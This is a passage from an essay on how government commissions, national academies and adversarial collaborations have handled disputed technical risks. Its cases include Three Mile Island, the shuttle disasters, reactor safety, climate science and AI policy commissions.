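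Kemeny's commission concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related": poor training, confusing procedures, and a regulator that had concentrated on equipment. It projected 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles, with about an even chance of none. Some 325,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the difference. Weinberg had described this limit with his 8 billion mice, but it did little harm to the inquiry because every reasonable estimate was tiny. The worst health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

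The Kemeny Commission on the Three Mile Island accident declined to say whether nuclear power was "safe enough" and left that question to the political process. It did not recommend a moratorium on new plants. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, complained that its members had carefully worded the report to avoid clear answers, and he took the industry's relief as evidence of this.

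The commission's account of the cause has lasted, but it underestimated the damage. It cited an NRC study that estimated that between zero and a few tons of fuel had melted, and it saw no indication that material hot enough to melt steel had touched the reactor vessel. Crews who got inside in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted and that some 20 tons had run down to the bottom of the vessel. The commission had warned, however, that nobody would know the extent of the damage until someone examined the core. Most later studies of cancer near the plant have supported its conclusion on health, though a 1997 reanalysis disputed it, and about 2,000 residents went to court over their illnesses.

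The government acted on nearly all of the Kemeny commission's recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called all of them necessary and feasible except the one to reorganise the NRC, which would have replaced its five commissioners with a single administrator chosen from outside the agency. Carter (1980), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan*, kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more authority. The utilities set up their own institute to raise training standards and inspect one another's plants.

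### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Ronald Reagan gave a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, 120 days to find out why. The commission found that the accident happened because cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. It also learned that on the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against going ahead, and their managers had overruled them under pressure from NASA.

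The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported in an appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out early flights, which expose design mistakes, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for a mature rocket and that great care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA's officials dismissed these statistics because the rockets had carried no people. They preferred to rely on "engineering judgment", even though their own engineers put the risk a thousand times higher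 than managers did.

Feynman blamed the gap partly on a habit of treating each safe return as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights, once to a third of their radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would fail only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman argued that a new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. He found the same reasoning about cracked turbine blades in the main engines, but not among the people who checked the flight software. There, a separate group took an adversarial attitude toward the programmers and treated any error found late as very serious.

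Feynman's own estimate of the risk was "of the order of a percent". The shuttles flew 135 times before they retired in 2011, and NASA lost two. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million; at 1 in 100 it would have been about two in five. Feynman already knew about Challenger when he made his estimate, so the later flights are a fairer test. One of those 110 flights ended in a loss, almost exactly what he would have predicted. Few disputes about the probability of a disaster get such a clear answer, and this one was resolved only after 25 years and the deaths of a second crew.

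The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the wing. NASA's administrator appointed an investigation board under a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, and had to loosen its ties to the agency after members of Congress questioned its independence. The board found that foam had come off on most of the flights NASA had pictures of. The design rules did not allow this, but managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem because the shuttles kept returning safely. During Columbia's flight, engineers had asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

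The board devoted a chapter to the resemblance to Challenger. By then, the Rogers Commission's finding about the joint had held up. NASA had redesigned the joint, and it never caused another accident. The finding about the organisation had not led to a lasting fix. Rogers had recommended an independent safety office, and NASA had created one at headquarters, so a count of adopted recommendations in 1990 would have included that one. But the safety staff in NASA's field centres still depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check.

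### The Reactor Safety Study

Inquiries held before an accident have no wreckage to examine, and the people they might embarrass can still say that nothing has happened. The largest early inquiry of this kind was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). It was less independent than a blue-ribbon commission. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), started the study in 1972 and hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct it part-time. About 60 people worked on it for three years, mostly at AEC headquarters, and it cost about $4 million.

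The AEC had hoped for good publicity. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the agency wanted to bury an earlier study that had estimated 3,400 deaths from a bad accident, and an unpublished update that put the worst case at perhaps 45,000. For months, AEC commissioner James Ramey resisted any study of consequences, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

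Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of failure tree, the method Weinberg had distrusted. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts or human errors that could have caused it. Wellock illustrates this with a parachutist, who dies only if both the main parachute and the reserve fail. The reserve may fail because it tangles or because it never opens, which requires both a broken rip cord and a fault in the automatic release. Multiplying and adding the probabilities along the branches gives the chance of a death. Simply multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one fire can damage two supposedly separate safety systems, this method greatly underestimates the chance that both will fail.

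The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and thought this estimate might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It predicted that most such accidents would hurt hardly anyone. An executive summary compared the danger with familiar risks. With 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor that did so, and a person living near a reactor had one chance in 5 billion of dying in a reactor accident in any year. The study did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, but these comparisons strongly implied that it was.

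Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired the committee that oversaw the NRC, was unhappy with the study, especially its summary. The NRC responded in 1977 by appointing seven reviewers, chosen to represent a wide range of views on nuclear safety. One came from the utilities' research institute, and another, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was a critic of the industry. After a year, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method was sound but poorly executed. The study team had used too little data, made statistical mistakes and handled common causes of failure badly. Because some of the team's assumptions exaggerated the danger and others understated it, the reviewers could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure that the margin of error was "greatly understated".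 The reviewers differed sharply on only one point. Von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show a core melt to be much rarer than experience had already established, and his doubt was recorded in a footnote.

This is probably the best example of a panel of opposed experts agreeing on a technical question before an accident. The panelists disagreed about how dangerous reactors were, which was the question in the headlines. They reached agreement by assessing the study instead, and all of them could see that it overstated the certainty of its findings.

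The NRC accepted the verdict within months. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable. The NRC also ordered that a copy of the review accompany every copy of the study sent out from then on. But Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the NRC had neglected the study's most useful results. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a small leak and human error destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

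The accident restored the study's reputation but didn't settle whether its estimate was right. American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by then, so an estimate of 1 in 20,000 implied about a 2% chance of a core melt. One unlikely event can't refute a probability, though it does suggest a wider margin of error. Kemeny's commission argued that, on the study's own figures, such an accident should have been expected. It presumably meant the leak and the damage that followed, since it did not know that so much of the core had melted. On the industry's side, however, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* calculated that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, which would make a melt in those 400 reactor-years a 1-in-600 event. The same calculation found the study's error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so even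 the study's defenders had come to agree with Lewis on that point.

### Do governments take the advice?

Cynics say that governments appoint commissions to put off a decision or deflect blame, and the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future could be their best example. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial place for the country's used reactor fuel, and the state fought the choice from then on. In 2010 President Barack Obama's administration gave up on the site and had the energy secretary appoint fifteen people, led by former congressman Lee Hamilton and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, to recommend a new policy. They were not to judge Yucca Mountain or propose another site.

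The members agreed, and in January 2012 they advised the government to look for communities willing to accept the waste, to start work promptly on both storage and burial, and to give the job to a new organisation with secure access to the money utilities had already paid for the work. The Energy Department endorsed most of this a year later. Senators introduced bills to create the organisation, but Congress did not pass them. More than a decade after the report, the fuel was still at dozens of sites around the country. Most experts already favoured deep burial, so there had been little technical disagreement to resolve. The dispute was about which state would take the waste, which no commission could decide.

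Broader research only partly supports the cynics. The political scientist Jordan Tama, who studied several dozen American commissions on national security, found that those appointed after a crisis had much more influence on policy than the rest. The Kemeny and Rogers commissions fit this pattern. Each reported within about six months of the accident it investigated, when the agencies involved were in no position to refuse. In Britain, it is harder even to find out what happens to an inquiry's advice. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 68 public inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six.

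Counting adopted recommendations can overstate a commission's influence, because members who want to be heard avoid proposing what they know their sponsor will refuse. It also gives every recommendation equal weight. In these inquiries the government readily accepted new training, hardware and procedures. It balked at a single head for the NRC, independent funding for NASA's safety staff and a new organisation for nuclear waste, all of which would have taken power from someone who already had it. Kemeny's commission had similarly found that repeated studies and criticisms of the NRC, from inside and outside, had led to very little improvement.

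### Commissions on AI

The commissions that American governments have appointed on AI have mainly dealt with questions other than catastrophe. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and asked how the country should advance the technology to meet its security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired its fifteen members, who included executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A federal judge had to rule that the law on open advisory committees applied to its meetings. Its final report in March 2021 was mostly about keeping ahead of China, and Congress wrote many of its proposals into defence bills. The commission did consider some grave dangers, and wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. But its assignment did not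 include whether humans might lose control of AI in general, so the adoption of its proposals is no evidence of how a government would treat an unwelcome answer to that question.

California's working group on AI came closer to settling its question. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against catastrophes, and announced that he would consult experts instead, which looked like a way to delay. Two computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Newsom asked them to analyze the capabilities and risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", models and to propose workable safeguards.

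Their report of June 2025 listed loss of control among the possible harms but did not estimate how likely it was. They argued that the state could act without knowing the likelihood. Citing tobacco and fossil fuel companies that had kept evidence of harm to themselves, they recommended that AI developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to test the models.

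Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, reworked a new one, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits, so no one outside a company has to check whether its claims are true. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far lower than human extinction and much easier for legislators to agree on. The working group took nine months and, like the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study, got results by not trying to settle the most contested number.

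The federal government's newest body is not independent. On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. They are supposed to coordinate federal efforts so that America continues to lead in AI, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives, and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. Their announced tasks do not include judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A day later, Trump had still not said what powers they would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence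 Force* (2026). If they did rule on the danger, the losing side could fairly object that they worked for the president and had orders to keep America in the lead.

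## How reliable are the reports of national academies?

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, non-profit societies of leading researchers that work under a charter Congress granted in 1863. Federal agencies pay for much of their advice but do not choose the people who give it, as a president does when appointing a commission. Unpaid experts write the academies' best-known product, the consensus study.

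### How a consensus study works

A study usually begins with a sponsor, often a federal agency acting on an order from Congress. The academies' staff and the sponsor negotiate a schedule, a price, and a "statement of task" that lists the questions to answer. According to the NAE, the engineering academy, a governing board has to approve the plan and occasionally turns a study down. Reviewers later check that the committee has answered every question in the statement and gone no further, so a sponsor can avoid a subject by leaving it out of the task.

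In *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the National Academies also rule out projects "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and promise to avoid those that would require value judgments. Read strictly, this policy would exclude much of what Weinberg called trans-science, and perhaps the question of whether future AI systems will escape human control.

Committee members serve as individuals and do not represent an employer or interest group. The National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* explains that for most studies the first appointments are provisional, and the public has 20 days to comment on whether the committee is balanced. The academies bar anyone with a financial conflict of interest unless no one else with the same expertise is available, in which case the academies must disclose the conflict. People with strong opinions may serve, and the academies try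 to balance those opinions.

The committee collects most of its evidence in open meetings but deliberates in private, and its drafts stay confidential even after the final report is published. Outside experts, whose names the committee doesn't know, then review the draft. The National Academies ask these reviewers whether the evidence supports the findings, not whether they agree with the findings. The committee must respond to every comment but may reject it, and one or two independent arbiters decide whether the responses are adequate. The sponsor sees the report only when it is final and cannot suggest changes. A member who still disagrees can publish a dissent, though few do. Most studies take one to two years and cost between several hundred thousand dollars and well over a million.

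Privacy lets members change their minds without embarrassment. In *Science on Stage* (2000), the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner argued that it also creates much of the academies' authority. He compared their reports to theatre. The audience sees a committee speaking with one voice, while the bargaining, discarded drafts and reviewers' complaints stay backstage. He examined three reports on diet. In one, from 1980, an academy board advised that healthy adults did not need to cut down on cholesterol, and critics discredited it by publicising some members' ties to the food industry. In 1985, another committee wanted to lower the recommended intake of certain vitamins, but its reviewers objected and the academy's president cancelled the report. After the dispute reached the newspapers, it was hard for the committee or its reviewers to claim that they simply spoke for science.

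If Hilgartner is right, readers of a unanimous report can't tell whether the members agreed from the start or compromised in the last week. That is a serious drawback for an official who wants to know how divided the experts are.

### Four reports and what became of them

In 1979 the White House asked the academy whether it could trust the first computer models of global warming. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a week at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They focused on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The models gave between 2 and 3.5°C. The group could find no overlooked process that would cancel much of this warming, so it lowered the bottom of the range by only half a degree. It was less sure about high clouds and raised the top by a full degree. Its final range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C the most likely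 value.

The estimate has lasted well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, was still giving Charney's range in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and kept 3°C as its best estimate. But Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range had survived partly because successive assessments kept the numbers while changing what they meant. Charney's group had called its margin a "probable error", which strictly means an even chance that the true value lies within the range, whereas the IPCC later called the same range "likely", meaning at least a two-in-three chance.

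Officials did little with the answer. In 1983 another academy committee accepted much the same science but advised more research rather than early limits on fossil fuels. The first federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars came in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026).

The academies' report on power lines and household wiring appeared in 1997, almost twenty years after Minnesota's farmers fought over the health effects of a very different line. A committee of 16 under the neurobiologist Charles Stevens reviewed more than 500 studies and concluded that the evidence did not show that electric and magnetic fields from power lines and household wiring harm people. The committee also reported that children who lived near heavy wiring were about one and a half times as likely to get leukaemia, but the fields that researchers measured in their homes did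 not explain why.

Within a year, a National Cancer Institute study of more than 600 children with leukaemia found no link to wiring. But in 2000, researchers who pooled data from earlier studies found about twice the usual rate of leukaemia among the few children exposed to the strongest fields. In 2002, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic", a label it later also gave aspartame. A pooled analysis of newer studies in 2022 found no increase. The committee's conclusion has held up, partly because it said only that nobody had shown a hazard and did not claim that there was none.

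The 2003 report on the polygraph, or lie detector, had a clearer message. The Energy Department wanted to know whether to use the machine to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, after a spying scare at one of them. The committee, led by the statistician Stephen Fienberg, found that a polygraph can tell lies from truth much better than chance when the questions concern a specific incident. Screening is much harder because spies are rare. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test at least as accurate as the research suggested. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 honest people would also fail, and only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it to fail only about 40 honest people, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

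No better test has since appeared that would change that calculation. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the later research in 2019 and found no reason to revise the committee's conclusions. The Energy Department first proposed to keep its polygraph programme unchanged, but cut it back after senators complained. By 2006 it had stopped routinely screening most of the staff concerned. Intelligence agencies and the FBI kept using the polygraph. They could point out that people sometimes confess when they believe the machine works, which the committee had accepted was possible.

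The 2016 report on genetically engineered crops was the most ambitious attempt to win over opponents. Its twenty-member committee, led by the entomologist Fred Gould, heard from some 80 speakers, many of them critics of the technology, and considered about 900 publications. The committee found no substantiated evidence that foods from the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to eat than other foods. It also found no sign that these crops had made American yields grow faster, and it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem. Later research has not overturned these findings.

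Many opponents of genetically engineered crops rejected the academies' 2016 report anyway. The campaign group Food & Water Watch attacked the academies' links with the industry before the report was published. In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the committee's twenty members had financial conflicts, such as patents or company research money, that the academies had not disclosed. The academies replied that they had followed their rules. Public concern also grew. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought genetically modified foods were worse for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. The committee had concluded that compulsory labels were not needed to protect health, but that labelling also involved social and economic choices, so Congress did not necessarily defy it by requiring labels within months.

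These are four prominent reports, not a random sample. Three of them mostly described what the evidence failed to show, which is easier to get right than a forecast. Charney's group made a forecast, so its success is more impressive.

### Greenhouse gases in 2025 and 2026

The hardest recent test of the academies' authority was over whether greenhouse gases are harmful, a question on which they had advised for decades. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that these gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate emissions of them from motor vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA relied on assessments by the academies' own research council, the IPCC and a federal research programme.

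In July 2025 the EPA under President Trump proposed to withdraw that finding. Its draft drew heavily on a new Energy Department report that questioned how serious climate change is. *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) says that the energy secretary chose the report's five authors, all known for contrarian views, and that emails show their task was to give the EPA a scientific case for repeal.

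The academies paid for a rapid study from their own endowments, without waiting for a sponsor, and appointed a 16-member committee under Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University. It reported on 17 September, seven weeks after the EPA's proposal and five days before the deadline for public comments. The National Academies (2025) announced that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence of harm was now "beyond scientific dispute". The committee could work quickly because it was summarising a large and mature literature. Its conclusion was expected, which made it easy for opponents to portray the study as advocacy.

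In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on open advisory committees by letting the rival report's five authors work in secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026).

Two weeks later the EPA repealed the 2009 finding anyway, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, but it had changed its argument. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2026), the agency stated that it was not relying on the five authors' report. It argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm locally or regionally, and that the meaning of the act was not a scientific question for the academies. The EPA even assumed that mainstream climate models were valid, and used them to calculate that eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only about 0.037°C by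 2100.

Environmental groups had warned that the EPA might lose in court if it ignored the academies, and Guillén and Chemnick think that it took the warning seriously. They are probably right, although the ruling against the five authors gave the agency another good reason to drop them. The academies therefore seem to have changed the government's reasoning but not its decision.

That effect may not last. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the repeal in March 2026, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). In September the EPA also revoked the limits on power plants. The same day, it issued a separate proposal arguing that greenhouse gases from power plants do not endanger health, according to *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign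 group. That proposal reopened the scientific question the agency had avoided in February.

The academies also came under direct pressure over another document, a manual on scientific evidence for judges that they had helped to produce. Republican state attorneys general complained that its climate chapter favoured people suing oil companies, and in July 2026 Trump ordered officials to look into the academies' federal funding. Within weeks, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reported that the academies had taken the chapter off their website while they reviewed how they had produced it, though they stressed that they were not reviewing climate science. The retreat was awkward because the academies' published principles include a promise not to remove past reports that have passed review.

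The complaint about the chapter had some basis. *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke (2026), says that more than 40% of the chapter's text on attributing extreme weather to climate change came from an article whose lead author works with a law firm that is suing oil companies. The chapter's authors have denied favouring such lawsuits. Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) reports that in late September the government had still not decided whether to bar the academies from federal contracts and grants. Sponsors may be unable to edit a report, but a government that funds much of an adviser's work can still penalise the adviser for findings it dislikes.

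### How agreement can hide the extremes

A group that must agree on every sentence tends to write sentences that nobody objects to. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. Their average is about 4% and their median is 1%, but they may agree only to call the disaster "unlikely". All ten think that is true, but a government reading it can't tell that their estimates of the probability, the number it most needs, differ by a factor of thirty.

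In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that something like this had happened with the West Antarctic ice sheet. Much of the sheet rests on rock below sea level, which could make it unstable, and it holds enough water to raise the oceans by several metres. In 2001 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, which a hurried reader would have taken to mean that the worst case had become less severe.

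Scientists had become more worried about the ice because satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up in ways the models could not reproduce. The IPCC could not agree on how to estimate the effect, so it left any further acceleration out of its projected range of sea-level rise. It disclosed this in the text and added that larger values were possible, but most people remembered the range. Oppenheimer and his colleagues accepted that consensus had been valuable in establishing that humans were warming the planet, but they thought that by 2007 governments also needed to hear about the possibilities on which experts could not agree.

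Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the part of the assessment on climate science, and several of its authors replied that the caveats were plain enough and that the published research did not support an upper limit. That is a fair defence of their honesty, but it does not really answer the complaint, because a planner who needs a number to set the height of a sea wall will use the one in the table.

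Governments can also soften the message when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The approval meeting usually lasts about a week, and delegates must agree on wording that no country objects to. The scientists attend and can reject any sentence that contradicts their chapters, which governments accept without editing. Delegates can therefore remove true statements fairly easily, though the scientists' veto makes it difficult to add false ones. In 2014, for example, delegates removed graphs of emissions by countries' income level from one summary, although the data stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a summary finds it harder to disown the science later.

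There is still a good case for consensus. Experts who must sign the same text have to answer one another's objections, which catches many individual mistakes. A joint statement is also much harder to exploit than a list of conflicting opinions. Tobacco companies used a few dissenting scientists to make a settled question look open, and the Energy Department's five authors show how easily a government can assemble dissenters. Extreme claims are also often wrong. The same 2007 assessment warned that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, a claim with no proper scientific basis that reviewers failed to remove.

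Disputes about catastrophe, however, are about unlikely outcomes, so a procedure that leaves those outcomes out is poorly suited to settling them. Reformers have proposed several ways to include the extremes while keeping the benefits of a joint report.

Academies can publish dissents, as one did with its 1980 report on low-dose radiation. The committee had split in 1979 over how to extrapolate from high doses, the same problem that had divided Gofman and Tamplin from their critics. Its final report adopted a compromise curve. The chairman, Edward Radford, published a dissent arguing that the resulting estimates were too low, while another member, Harald Rossi, published one arguing that they were too high. In 1990 a successor committee raised the estimates severalfold, which brought them closer to Radford's view. Readers in 1980 could not have known which dissenter to believe, but they could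 see how far apart serious experts were. Hilgartner's work suggests that academies do not encourage dissents because they expose disagreements that would otherwise stay private.

Another remedy is to state a level of confidence for each finding. The IPCC does this with a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. However, when David Budescu and colleagues tested these terms on volunteers in 2009, people typically read them as less extreme than defined, even with the definitions available.

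The third is structured expert elicitation, in which analysts ask experts separately for probabilities and then combine the answers by a fixed rule. Some versions first test the experts on questions whose answers the analysts know, and give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used this method with 22 ice-sheet specialists. They reported in 2019 that, if emissions stayed high, the range with a 90% chance of containing the actual sea-level rise by 2100 extended above 2 metres. Two years later the IPCC drew on this work, among other evidence, and kept a likely range of roughly 60 centimetres to 1 metre for very high emissions, but added in its summary that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

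Nobody will know for decades whether that warning was justified, and some later modelling has made the fastest kinds of Antarctic collapse look less probable. In an elicitation, specialists who all learned from the same models may make the same mistake, and doing well on test questions about known quantities does not guarantee skill at predicting an unprecedented event. Elicitation does, however, give officials the spread of expert opinion, which a unanimous report tends to hide.

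## Do opponents who study a question together come to agree?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who have published against each other choose a question, design a study that both sides consider fair, and report the results together. They work directly on their dispute, whereas a committee that must agree on every sentence can leave out whatever its members dispute. Unlike a science court, the collaboration has no judges to rule on who is right. Supporters want it to replace the usual exchange in journals, where one side publishes a critique, the other replies, and the critic answers the reply, generally without anyone conceding much.

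### The procedure

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) traces adversarial collaboration to a dispute between two psychologists about setting goals for workers. Miriam Erez had found that people do better when they help choose their goals, while Gary Latham had found that taking part in the choice makes no difference if the goals are equally hard. They asked Edwin Locke, a colleague they both trusted, to mediate. The three compared the two sets of experiments step by step, listed the differences that might matter, and designed four new experiments to test them.

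Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) reported that most of the conflict between Latham's and Erez's results came from how the experimenters had presented goals to people. Erez's experimenters had simply told people what goal to reach, while Latham's had also explained the goal and encouraged them. An explained goal worked about as well as one people had helped choose, but a bare instruction did not, so both original findings were sound.

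The collaboration reported in Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) was less tidy. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had invented a character named Linda, an outspoken young woman who had been politically active. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that the mistake disappears if researchers ask how many of 100 such women fit each description. He also thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean the two groups added together, and he proposed two clearer phrases.

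Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter, and Kahneman and Hertwig stated their predictions before the experiments. When the list of descriptions was padded with irrelevant ones, people made the mistake with every phrase. Without the padding, the mistake disappeared with Hertwig's phrases. Both men accepted these results but interpreted them differently, and the article contains both interpretations.

The three then drew up a protocol for others to follow. The opponents agree on a first study, and each writes down which results would change their mind and how they would explain an unwelcome result. The arbiter keeps this record, because people who dislike a result tend to misremember what they predicted. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will probably be inconclusive and that each may propose another. The arbiter controls the data, writes the neutral parts of the joint article, and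 may publish with one side if the other pulls out.

### The record in psychology

In 2022 Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark searched for every adversarial collaboration that had produced new data and contacted 87 participants from 18 projects. Only 29, from 13 projects, took part. About 34% of them reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

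These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. All the replies came from people whose projects had finished or nearly finished, and none from people who had abandoned one. The participants also judged their own changes of mind, sometimes years afterwards. Scholars who expect to lose may decline to take part, which would help explain why nobody admitted defeat. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less central members of a school of thought when its leaders refuse.

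Most participants reported little or no personal conflict, most rated the work above their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. They found it slower and harder than an ordinary project. Language models might reduce the labour, and Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have tried using them in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

An arbiter of several projects told Isch and colleagues that the results usually showed both sides had been exaggerating. A study of income and happiness fits this description. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that everyday happiness stops rising once people earn about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Mellers as arbiter, the two reanalysed Killingsworth's data and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people and keeps rising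 among the rest.

Psychologists can often end a dispute by studying the question together because many of their disputes are about when an effect appears, so each side can be right under different conditions. It is harder for both sides to be right about whether a technology will cause a catastrophe.

### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far shows that a fair test can do little to persuade people who did not agree to it. It compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters expected to find it mainly at the back of the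 brain.

Supporters of both theories helped to write the predictions, and teams that favoured neither collected the data. These teams showed pictures to 256 people while recording brain activity in three ways. If the workspace theory was right, the front of the brain should have shown a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers mostly failed to find the second burst. If integrated information theory was right, areas at the back should have stayed synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this sustained synchronisation. *Nature* published the results in April 2025.

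Neither side gave up its theory. Defenders of each attributed the failed predictions partly to details of the experiment, such as how few electrodes covered the relevant areas. A fiercer dispute had started outside the collaboration in September 2023, a few months after the organisers announced their first results, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected in particular to press coverage that treated it as a leading theory. A large group of critics repeated the charge in another journal in March 2025, and the theory's supporters published a reply.

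Another collaboration on consciousness has run into a problem choosing experiments. Its organisers wanted experiments about which every competing theory made a prediction, but *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that this search can end in a compromise on something peripheral to the theories. A theory can then fail the test without its supporters having to give up much that they care about.

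### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Researchers first tried to bring opponents together over catastrophic AI risk in a forecasting contest. The US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, along with "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

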